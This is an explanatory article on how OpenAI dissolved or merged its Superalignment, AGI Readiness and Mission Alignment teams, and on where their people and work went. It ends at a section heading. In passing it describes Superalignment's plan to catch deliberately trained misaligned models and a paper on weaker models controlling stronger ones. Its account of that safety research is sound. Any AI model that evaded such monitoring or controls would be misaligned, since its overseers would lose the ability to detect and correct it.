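# OpenAI's AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Model Behavior teams: what they did and why they ended

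## How was OpenAI's safety work organised when these teams were formed?

Between October 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, closed or absorbed three teams whose work related to the safety and social effects of its AI systems. The AGI Readiness team worked on policies to help the company and the wider world prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Fortune (2024). The Mission Alignment team, which chief executive Sam Altman announced in September 2024, was meant to promote the company's stated mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The Model Behavior team shaped how ChatGPT deals with its users, from its tone to how readily it agrees with them. Other groups were responsible for OpenAI's main safety work in mid-2024, and the company had just broken up the best known of them.

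### From research laboratory to product company

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its April 2018 charter defines its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on economic performance, and the charter does not specify who decides when a system meets it. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, called AGI an "overloaded phrase" in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* and wrote that it suggests more of a yes-or-no threshold than makes sense.

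The charter commits OpenAI to the research needed to make AGI safe. It also commits OpenAI to building the most capable systems, on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to influence how AGI affects society. Building these systems is very expensive, so OpenAI set up a company under the nonprofit's control, capped what investors could earn, and began to sell access to its models. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made OpenAI a consumer business.

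By mid-2024 the commercial side was growing fast. Goldman (2024) noted in *Exodus at OpenAI* that within a few months the company had hired a chief financial officer, a chief product officer and a former Meta executive to run strategic initiatives. Altman had said that spring that he would spend billions of dollars a year pursuing AGI but had to keep finding the funding. Hetzner (2024) concluded in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* that OpenAI therefore had to keep delivering results ahead of rivals such as Google. Under that pressure, every safety group in the company competed for staff, chips and attention.

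### Four kinds of work that go by the name of safety

Press reports often use "safety" for four kinds of work that call for different skills. In mid-2024 they sat in different parts of OpenAI.

- Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. OpenAI has done it for most of its history: Paul Christiano led it from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that now sits above the company. From July 2023 its most prominent home was the Superalignment team. After May 2024 it belonged to the research division, under the cofounder John Schulman.
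- Safeguards and risk testing deal with models that the public is using or soon will be. Safety Systems, under Lilian Weng, was responsible for the safety of deployed models, and Preparedness, under Aleksander Mądry, measured whether models could cause catastrophic harm.
- Policy and societal research covers such matters as how governments should regulate AI and what it will do to jobs. Brundage's team did this, first under the name Policy Research and then as AGI Readiness.
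- The design of model behaviour means deciding what an assistant should do where the right answer is not obvious: when to refuse, say, or how much to flatter. This was the Model Behavior team's work. Much of it takes effect in post-training, the stage after a model's first large training run that turns it into a usable assistant.

Policy research and behaviour design are alignment-adjacent, meaning they bear on whether AI is safe and beneficial but are not alignment research. The Mission Alignment team's work was also alignment-adjacent. The "alignment" in its name refers to the company's alignment with its mission, not to the training of models.

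The four always overlapped. Christiano's alignment research contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This became a standard way of turning models into products. Goldman argues more broadly that some of the best ways of controlling today's models came from researchers who worried mainly about future AGI. Brundage also credits his policy teams with starting OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its faults, which would ordinarily count as risk testing.

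Still, outsiders tended to count only the technical groups. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) divided the company's safety staff into three teams, leaving out policy research and model behaviour: one for the risks of current tools, Superalignment for future systems, and Preparedness. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the rulebook for catastrophic risk that prompted the Axios article, lists Policy Research among several teams that Preparedness was to consult before reporting to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises the company's leadership. Preparedness ran the evaluations and wrote the reports.

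OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024 to advise it on safety decisions (OpenAI, 2024). Alongside the directors, the committee included the chief scientist and the heads of Preparedness, Safety Systems, Alignment Science and Security. None of these five technical and policy experts came from Brundage's team or Model Behavior.

### Superalignment

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI launched an alignment research team whose fate shaped how people interpreted the later closures. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. It focused on superintelligence, a level of ability well beyond AGI, which the company thought could arrive within the decade.

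OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. People will not be able to do this reliably for systems much smarter than they are, so the method will stop working just when a failure could mean "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". The Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system of roughly human ability that would do alignment research, and run it on vast amounts of computing power.

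OpenAI planned to reach this goal in three steps. First, the team would develop a training method for tasks that people find hard to judge. AI systems would help grade other AI systems, and researchers would study how models generalise from supervised tasks to tasks that nobody can supervise. Second, the team would validate its models by automating the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs in their internal workings. Third, it would deliberately train misaligned models and check that its methods caught them. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems.

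OpenAI also promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to superintelligence alignment over four years. Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips on which AI models train and run. The 20% applied only to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the company's total as OpenAI acquired more. OpenAI set no schedule for providing the compute within the four years. It also expected "many teams to contribute" to the work, so the Superalignment team could not be sure of receiving all of the promised compute.

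Ten months later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the Superalignment team had never received anything close to that share, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI reset its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity in between. The team's regular budget was far below 20%, and managers routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. One source said that nobody ever told the team what the pledge meant in practice, for example whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk at the end.

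On that last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024, since a tiny first-year share would have been part of the plan. But the refusals make it hard to believe that anyone was following such a plan. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not answer his questions. Leike, however, said publicly that his team had at times been "struggling for compute".

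The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when the board fired Altman with Sutskever's vote and then took him back after the staff rebelled. Sutskever never returned to work. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The sources said Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough standing in the company to win it compute. If so, the team's resources depended far more on one executive's influence than on a published commitment. The team did produce research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

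Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, and Leike resigned within hours. Three days later Leike explained his reasons on X, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) also quotes him as saying that he had long disagreed with the leadership over the company's core priorities, "until we reached a breaking point".

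The same day, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024) reported the end of the team. OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. The company told Axios (*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024) that this had begun "weeks ago", which would put the decision before the resignations. Kahn reports that the company told the remaining members, about 25 people, only after Leike had left. Both accounts can be true if managers had started the change before they announced it to the team.

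Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that safety needed "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and harmony between safety and capabilities. They emphasised testing the models then in development more than theories about controlling much stronger ones. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published some months before the Superalignment launch, had already called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, and said the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models. A separate team with its own compute pledge was something of an exception to how OpenAI's leaders thought about safety.

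Leike was well placed to know what resources his team received, but he had lost an argument over them, so he was not a neutral witness to the company's priorities. Sutskever, his co-leader, was more positive when he left, saying he was confident that the company's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial". Kahn reports that departing staff at the time had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested equity if they criticised it. Altman said that he had not known of the provision and that OpenAI had never used it, and the company dropped the policy later that month. Praise or silence from people who left before then, including Sutskever, is therefore weak evidence of what they thought.

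### Dissolved teams and merged teams

"Dissolved" and "integrated" described the same event, and the same choice of words comes up with each of the later teams. A team is dissolved when it stops existing and its members spread over several others. Its projects then continue only if somebody in the new teams takes them up. A team is merged when it moves, largely whole, under another team's leader. Its members and projects stay together, but the new leader has their own priorities.

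Neither event shows by itself that the work stopped, because researchers can take their projects with them. A team's existence doesn't show that its work is going well, either. Superalignment had two eminent leaders and a public pledge during the months when it could not get chips. Better evidence is who took over the tasks, how many of the people stayed and what resources they had.

Some of that evidence exists for Superalignment. OpenAI said the work would continue in its research unit under Schulman. Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards* gave his new title as Head of Alignment Science. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April 2024, told Goldman that some of the team's remaining members had moved to groups where they could work on similar projects. He also said that about 16 of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI who had worked on AGI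 safety were left by August. His count covers more than the Superalignment team, and he made it from outside the company as a declared critic, but Goldman's article names eight of the people who had left, including Schulman, in addition to Sutskever and Leike.

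## What did the AGI Readiness team do, and what happened to its work?

On 23 October 2024, Miles Brundage announced that he was leaving OpenAI after just over six years and that the company was breaking up the AGI Readiness team. He had joined as a research scientist on the Policy team and later became head of Policy Research. In his last role, Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, he advised OpenAI's executives and board. Brundage describes the work of Policy Research and AGI Readiness together, so it is not always clear which team did what.

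### What the two teams produced

Brundage says his teams drove OpenAI's first several system cards, as well as its external red teaming. OpenAI publishes a system card with a model to describe how it tested the model, what risks it found and what it did about them. Both practices have since spread. The leading AI companies now publish technical reports on many of their safety tests and bring in outside red teams for some of them, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026).

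The teams also published research. Obsolete's *End of an Era*, a critical account of Brundage's exit, mentions a February 2019 paper he wrote with Sutskever and others on the policy implications of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Later subjects included the regulation of frontier models (the most capable ones), AI agents (which carry out multi-step tasks for users), and compute governance. Compute governance relies on the fact that governments can track and restrict advanced chips far more easily than they can control software or ideas. Brundage thought policy lagged well behind this research, and complained that the US agency overseeing chip exports lacked the staff and money to know where the chips went.

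Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, joined OpenAI in 2021 to help set safety rules for the service that outside developers use to access its models. She later moved to Policy Research, where she worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, how to govern agents, and whether AI systems might become sentient. In May 2026 she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the company's charitable mission. She told the jury that AGI Readiness studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that the team was particularly worried that a few companies would come to control a disproportionate share of the world's AI capability.

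The work also covered economics. An old OpenAI job advert, *Researcher, Economic Impacts*, mentions the Policy Research team and describes AGI as a potential source of economic disruption. The researcher was to study the economic effects of current systems and develop tools for predicting those of future ones. By 2024, AGI Readiness had a sub-team for this work, Economic Research, under Pamela Mishkin.

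Brundage's job narrowed over the years. According to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, he had once developed safety testing methods and studied current questions of national and international governance, but by the end he dealt only with a possible superhuman AGI. Meanwhile, OpenAI had hired senior people from politics and government, including Anna Makanju, a former national security official in the Obama administration, and Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative. These two had taken over some of the near-term policy research. That left Brundage's team with the most distant questions, which are the easiest for a busy company to postpone.

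### What "not ready" meant

In his last role, Brundage came to distinguish OpenAI's readiness to look after increasingly powerful AI capabilities from the world's readiness to manage them, which includes regulating OpenAI and its competitors. One can exist without the other. For example, a company with excellent safeguards might still release its models in countries whose governments have no means of checking them.

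Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He used "ready for AGI" as shorthand for being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely, securely and beneficially, not for being ready on one particular day. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute his statement, though newspapers and newsletters repeated it widely, and out of context it can sound like a whistleblower's charge. He was describing the present, and he treated whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time as a separate question. He thought that would depend on how safety and security culture developed, how regulation shaped companies' incentives, and how hard the technical problems turned out to be. He considered recent additions to OpenAI's board a step in the right direction.

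Still, he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career. He had told the executives and the board what the gaps at OpenAI were, but he did not list them in public, so outsiders lack the details they would need to check his overall verdict.

### The levels paper

Brundage's team had been working on an alternative to treating AGI as something a system either is or isn't. In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale of AI progress. According to The Decoder, Level 1 is chatbots, Level 2 is "reasoners" that solve problems about as well as people do, and Level 3 is agents that can take actions. Level 4 systems can invent things, and Level 5 systems can do the work of an entire organisation. A source told Bloomberg that OpenAI believed it was close to reaching Level 2.

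The scale left much undefined. Fortune (2024) asked where artificial superintelligence would fall on it, and noted that Google DeepMind had published a very different scale that did not include doing an organisation's work. The AGI Readiness team took on working out the details of the framework. A more detailed version would let a company decide what precautions it needs at each stage, rather than wait for a single moment called AGI.

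Brundage hoped that he and OpenAI would publish a paper on the levels soon. There is no sign that they did. During OpenAI's later contract talks with Microsoft, TMCnet's *OpenAI–Microsoft Rift Centers on AGI Trigger Clause*, a trade blog commentary, still described the paper as internal and confidential. The contract restricted Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models if OpenAI officially declared it had reached AGI, so any OpenAI paper on how to classify AI systems could have been used in the negotiations. That would have been a commercial reason to keep the paper private, but TMCnet was retelling other people's reporting and does not establish that anyone at OpenAI withheld it for that reason.

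### Why Brundage left

Brundage gave several reasons for leaving and found it hard to say which mattered most. He had no time for some research topics he thought important. OpenAI had also become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules and thought it reasonable for a company to have some, but for him the constraints had "become too much".

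Press accounts made Brundage's complaint sound harsher. Meyer wrote that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what Brundage could say in published research, and Obsolete concluded that the company was policing him too harshly. In his post, Brundage did not name any paper that OpenAI had blocked. Both articles connect his complaint with Altman's reported earlier attack on Helen Toner, then a board member, over a paper she co-wrote that implicitly criticized OpenAI.

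The post contains opinions that would have been awkward to publish under OpenAI's name. Brundage rejected the idea that democracies should race autocracies to build advanced AI. He thought a racing mentality would encourage companies to cut corners on safety and would raise the chance of an attack on Taiwan, where much of the world's chip industry is. Obsolete points out that Altman was among the prominent people arguing for such a race. Brundage also wanted regulation, because companies' interests differ from society's and because each company suspects its rivals of cutting corners but cannot check. A few weeks earlier, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that OpenAI had formally opposed.

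Brundage also wanted independence. He thought people were right to question policy ideas from a company with money at stake, and that working with colleagues every day had probably biased him somewhat. He believed policymakers would act only if they saw the matter as urgent, and wrote that warnings from industry about the speed of progress are "often dismissed as hype".

Finally, Brundage had done much of what he set out to do. OpenAI's leaders had heard much of his advice about the company's own readiness, and he could do more about the world's readiness from outside. Obsolete quotes a sceptical commenter on X, who replied that an adviser in such a fast-moving field would hardly run out of things to say, so his audience had probably stopped listening. That is possible, but it can't be confirmed or ruled out from Brundage's post.

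Brundage called his post at OpenAI essentially his dream job, said he was excited to see the company invest more in safety culture, and told readers that most people would find few jobs with more impact than one there. OpenAI offered his future organisation money, credits for using its models and early access to new ones, and promised not to review the organisation's publications in return. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to.

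Obsolete suggests a tactical reason for such politeness. A public attack might put pressure on OpenAI, but it would also discourage safety-minded people from working there, which would be harmful if the company's culture could still change. This theory is hard to test because any praise could be read as tactical. A simpler reason to be cautious about the post is that Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, were among the many people who commented on drafts. The post is good evidence of the reasons Brundage was willing to give in front of his employer, but he may have had others. He was at least freer to speak than the people who left before OpenAI dropped its threat to take back departing employees' equity.

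His farewell memo to staff, which Obsolete reproduces, is more pointed. He wrote that OpenAI had limited time to improve its culture and processes, and that it would make bad decisions if people gave in to groupthink. Some colleagues had told him they were sad to lose someone who was often willing to raise concerns. He replied that speaking up usually has milder consequences than people expect, and that they had an obligation to do so themselves.

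### Whether the team ended because he left

Brundage announced his resignation and the end of the team together in a post and a memo, but he didn't say in either that one caused the other. In a statement quoted by Quartz, OpenAI supported his decision to do research outside industry and praised his contributions, but didn't explain why the team had to close.

The reorganisation had started before the announcement. Economic Research, which Brundage said had been a sub-team of AGI Readiness "until recently", was moving to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Four weeks earlier, Altman had announced the Mission Alignment team, which was to receive some of the projects. Managers may have made these changes because they knew Brundage was leaving, but the changes may also have helped to drive him out. Meyer conjectured that losing the economists, after losing some of his near-term policy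 work, finally prompted Brundage to leave. People in Silicon Valley call this "getting layered", which happens when a growing company hires senior people over its early employees, whose jobs shrink. Brundage did not immediately respond to Meyer's requests for comment.

The evidence shows only that Brundage's resignation and the end of the team happened at about the same time. But OpenAI could have appointed a successor. It divided the team's work instead, and that was the company's decision, whatever Brundage's reasons for resigning were.

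### Where the people and projects went

OpenAI moved Economic Research as a unit to another department, under a new boss, and dissolved the rest of the AGI Readiness team. Brundage said that the other members would go to various teams and that he was working with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment. Brundage did not say which projects. Platformer reported that OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in early 2026.

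Brundage also did not name anyone to take over his job of advising the executives and the board on readiness. Projects can move to another team with their documents and staff, but it is harder to hand over the role of a senior person who has known the company for six years and regularly raises objections.

Campbell testified that OpenAI told her it was going to dissolve the team and that members could look for other jobs inside the company. She looked for one that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, found none, and left towards the end of 2024. According to the Mendocino Voice, she told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without this kind of work. The newspaper's chronology is imprecise, since it says she heard at the end of 2024 that Superalignment would also close, when that team had already been gone for months.

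Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, and her evidence suited their case, but it matches what she told colleagues when she left a year and a half earlier. In her farewell message she thanked OpenAI for supporting neglected and slightly odd policy research, and regretted that she could see no place to continue it there. She also reminded them that the mission was more than building AGI, and that the current approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems. Other members may have found suitable posts, but her experience shows that the offer of a transfer did not guarantee that the work would survive.

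### Economic Research under the chief economist

Economic Research is the part of AGI Readiness whose later history is easiest to follow. Before joining OpenAI, Chatterji advised the Obama and Biden White Houses and was chief economist at the US Department of Commerce. According to a WIRED investigation summarised in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, he reports to Lehane, who became chief global affairs officer. The executive who manages OpenAI's relations with governments and the public therefore also oversees its research on AI's economic effects.

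WIRED reported in late 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing the team's negative findings, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly quit over this. One was Tom Cunningham, an economist. He had co-written research on how people use ChatGPT, according to his staff profile at METR, the nonprofit AI evaluator where he now works.

According to Gizmodo, Cunningham said in his farewell message that the team was already more or less working as OpenAI's advocacy arm. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* gives a milder version, in which he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm". Both rely on WIRED, whose sources described the message. The milder version is a complaint about pressure on the researchers, which could be true even if every paper they published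 was sound.

Kwon replied in an internal Slack message, seen by WIRED, that OpenAI should help build solutions as well as point out problems, because it is one of the companies bringing the technology into the world. This is a reasonable view of a company's responsibilities, but it does not answer the complaint. A finding that AI is destroying a certain kind of job is useful even without a remedy, and favouring findings that come with solutions would delay or suppress some of the most important ones.

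OpenAI has also changed how it describes the team's purpose. Its old job advert was about understanding and predicting economic effects. In a later one, it calls Economic Research its central hub for "understanding and communicating" them, with the aim of shaping both the company's strategy and the wider debate. The wording of job adverts is weak evidence, but it fits the team's new place in the company.

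Economic Research has published a great deal since Cunningham left. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) covers 921 occupations and 148 million American jobs, and sorts them by whether they face automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. The framework's first criterion is whether AI can perform a meaningful share of an occupation's tasks. Meeting it does not amount to a forecast that the jobs will disappear, because customers may want to deal with a person, an institution may need someone to hold accountable, or lower prices may raise demand so much that employment grows. OpenAI's *Mapping Europe's AI Workforce Opportunity* extended the framework to the European Union in June 2026, on the grounds that licensing rules and local institutions affect how quickly jobs change.

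OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) finds that workers use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation and come to use it regularly for some of them. If those regular tasks become formal responsibilities, jobs could broaden without a change in title. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours.

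The tone of this work is mostly reassuring, and so is Chatterji's. At the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra in June 2026, he said that the mass job losses many people feared had not happened, even in software development, where forecasters had expected them first. 杨 writes in *AI会带来失业？*, a Chinese news report on his remarks, that the central bank's own researchers had also seen no sign of large-scale layoffs caused by AI.

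The published work doesn't show whether Cunningham was right, because he complained about findings that were not published. The April report does identify occupations at risk of automation, so OpenAI has not suppressed the subject. OpenAI's website lists the two jobs reports and the September study under "Global Affairs", the name of Lehane's department, which does little to separate research from advocacy.

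OpenAI has also given outsiders more data and access, which answers the complaint better than Kwon's message does. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) accompanied a release of data on how consumers in nearly 100 countries use ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work activity. Economists can download the data, compare it with other indicators and publish whatever they find, although OpenAI chose what to release. The company also set up an Economic Research Exchange, in which selected outside researchers work on projects with its economists (OpenAI, 2026). Those researchers have less freedom, because OpenAI picks the projects partly for their fit with its priorities and puts them through its own review.

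### Brundage's work outside OpenAI

Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025 and launched it publicly in January 2026. AVERI aims to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal, according to *Miles Brundage*, a profile by IFP, the think tank where he is also a fellow. Kahn reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, towards the $13 million it needed for 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors include current and former employees of frontier AI companies, but no executives.

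In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two other companies have offered the institute credits for using their models. He lists no AI developer among its funders, and no single donor provides most of its money.

Brundage uses "audit" to mean something more demanding than the external testing his team began at OpenAI. Auditors would verify what a developer says about its safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against agreed standards. They would need secure access to information that the company does not publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets out the scheme. Its co-authors come from more than two dozen organisations, and not all of them endorse every claim in it. The scheme grades audits by how much confidence they can give. As Kahn explains, Level 1 involves some outside testing with limited access,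 much like the evaluations that AI companies already commission. Level 4 would be rigorous enough to support international agreements. The testing that Brundage's team introduced at OpenAI is closest to Level 1.

His experience there shaped the argument. He told Kahn that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts and that the companies "kind of write their own rules". Brundage argues that the case for audits does not depend on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Industries grew up to test electrical goods and protect online payments, and the people who built them did not have to believe that electricity or the internet would end the world. He thinks AI should get similar scrutiny even if it is only as important as those technologies, and that the case is stronger if it is more dangerous. He also observes that scrutiny of a technology usually rises either very slowly or in a jump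 after an accident that kills many people, and he would like AI to avoid both. He drew this pattern from rough scores that he had AI systems produce, and he warns readers not to take the details too seriously.

Auditing AI companies poses practical difficulties, some of which Brundage raises himself. Few people have both the technical and the governance knowledge that an auditor needs, and the companies they would audit can offer them very high salaries. He hopes to address this with mixed teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity companies, safety nonprofits and universities. If demand grows too fast, auditors may produce many poor audits to meet deadlines and make a profit. He therefore wants a body to inspect the auditors, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. Companies also have secrets to protect. One of AVERI's projects is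 a method for rating the quality of a company's internal tests without revealing the data in them.

In an April 2026 interview on *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the weaknesses of the AI safety laws that California and New York had passed. Brundage argued for auditing the organisations that build AI as a whole, rather than one model at a time. Such audits would cover the first of his two kinds of readiness, a company's own preparedness. At OpenAI he assessed this as an employee and reported privately to the company's leaders, whereas an auditor would assess it from outside for customers, insurers, investors and governments. AVERI does not plan to become a commercial auditor and has no power to demand access, so its plan depends on those groups refusing to deal with AI companies that deny auditors access, or on legislators requiring companies to grant it.

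## What was the Mission Alignment team, and who does its work now?

Mission Alignment, which was to inherit some of AGI Readiness's projects, began as a job for one person. On 25 September 2024 Mira Murati resigned as OpenAI's chief technology officer, saying she wanted time for her own exploration. Later that day Altman announced that Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, another research leader, were leaving too (O'Brien, 2024, *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*). Altman said the three had decided independently. In the same message he named Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher who had joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017, as Head of Mission Alignment.

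Achiam was to work across the company to make sure that everything, including the culture, was in place for OpenAI to succeed at its mission. He would report directly to Altman, as would the new heads of research and security. Altman described a role for one person, but a team later formed around Achiam. By early 2026 it had seven employees according to Platformer, or six to seven according to Data Phoenix. The difference may depend on whether Achiam is counted. He is the only member whose work outsiders can follow in any detail.

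### Three accounts of its purpose

Altman's brief for Achiam was about the company's own conduct. Business Today's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reacts as longtime CTO Mira Murati steps down* (2024) likewise described Achiam's task as keeping OpenAI true to its broader goals.

When the team closed, OpenAI described it more modestly, as "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission", according to Data Phoenix. That role does not require objecting to anything the company does. The earlier description implied responsibility for whether the company is in a fit state to achieve its mission, which would give someone grounds to object to a product launch or a lawsuit.

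Some of the press gave a third account, in which the team worked on the safety of AI models. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, wrote that OpenAI had formed it to keep its models safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. She called its closure the second time OpenAI had disbanded a core safety unit, after Superalignment. Her article appeared in Business Today, which had described Achiam's job quite differently in 2024. Data Phoenix's account was closer to Altman's, giving the example of keeping internal operations consistent with the mission, but it also mentioned safe and trustworthy AI development and paired the team with Superalignment.

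Achiam's own account of his work is the best evidence against the model-safety account. In a February 2026 talk, published as a transcript by OpenAI (2026), he said that as head of mission alignment he had concentrated on how AI might affect international security, how philanthropies could use AI to help people, and what new kinds of risk might fall outside existing safety frameworks. None of this involves training or testing models. His biography on the same page says that he supports OpenAI "in defining and evangelizing the mission". It gives his old title in the present tense, so OpenAI probably wrote it while he held the job, before anyone had to explain why the team was closing.

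"Support function" therefore describes the team's work promoting the mission, but not the rest of its work. Defining a mission is a more senior task than explaining it, and research on unfamiliar risks is not ordinarily a support function. Altman's account fits the job's original rank and breadth, although he did not say how Achiam was supposed to fix the culture or what would happen if other executives disagreed with him. In practice, the team seems to have been a small policy and communications group whose leader also researched AI's effects on society, which makes it more like AGI Readiness than Superalignment.

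The word "alignment" explains much of the confusion. In AI research it nearly always refers to the behaviour of models, and OpenAI had dissolved a famous team with the word in its name only four months before Altman used it for Achiam's job. Achiam had also spent years on technical safety research, so he could easily have been taken for an alignment researcher running an alignment team. As a result, both Panda and Data Phoenix counted Mission Alignment as the second closure of its kind. They passed over AGI Readiness, which had closed in between and whose work was more like Mission Alignment's.

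Achiam did connect the two meanings. He said in the February talk that he had started with the technical side of safety and gradually concluded that some questions about what is safe have no technical answer, because society has to negotiate what risk it will accept. People say what they feel good and bad about, somebody turns this into specifications that everyone can agree on, and engineers build those into the technology. On this view, a company could train a model to follow its instructions perfectly and still do harm, because it had never agreed with anyone outside the company on what the instructions should be. But thinking about that negotiation is very different from writing a specification for a model, and nothing Achiam has said about the team suggests that it wrote one.

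### What the team produced

Little public output can be traced to Mission Alignment. Achiam gave a talk on "the challenge of the Intelligence Age" at The Curve, a 2025 conference, while he led the team. A paper on AI and international security came out in February 2026, when he moved to his next job. He had already been working on that subject as head of mission alignment, so some of the research probably dates from then. It is unclear what happened to the projects that Brundage handed over.

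This is an unfair measure of a team whose job was partly internal. Achiam said that OpenAI constantly faces complicated questions about how its technology will "show up in the world", and that he liked to join those conversations and argue for the public interest. He described this as giving his "two cents", which suggests that he was an adviser whom others could overrule, and he gave no example of a decision he had changed. He also encouraged colleagues to take opportunities to help people and to treat risks soberly, which he called difficult because so many cases were "shades of gray".

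### Achiam's criticism of OpenAI's subpoenas

He once argued in public. On 10 October 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics. Goldman (2025) recounts the dispute in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. In August a sheriff's deputy had brought Calvin a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. It demanded, among other things, all his private communications about SB 53, a California bill that Encode had worked on and that he said OpenAI had tried to weaken. The bill, which became law at the end of September, requires developers of the most capable models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.

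OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote that the brief and Encode's incomplete disclosure of its funding raised "legitimate questions about what is going on", and that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and that the lawsuit was a pretext. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, also received a subpoena. He said he would happily have answered a question about Musk's money, but that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of everyone his group had talked to about the company's restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

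Kwon's argument is a stronger reason to ask who funded Encode than to ask for Calvin's messages about a state bill, though lawyers often write such requests broadly.

Achiam joined in on X the same day, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but thought the company could fight him using information that was already public, and that there were many productive ways to engage with a bill like SB 53. He wrote that OpenAI had a duty to all of humanity and must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

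One would expect this from someone whose job was to hold the company to its mission, and it is hard to reconcile with a support function that explains the mission to others. But Achiam wrote in a personal capacity. He evidently did not think that being head of mission alignment entitled him to say publicly that the company was acting against its mission, and he feared for his career when he did. He also spoke about two months after Calvin received the subpoena. He may have objected inside the company earlier, or he may not have known about the subpoena.

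Achiam's thread had no visible effect on the legal dispute. Kwon publicly defended the subpoenas. Encode had already refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin said that OpenAI had not responded since. Achiam kept his job for another four months, and there is no evidence that the thread contributed to the end of his team.

### The closure

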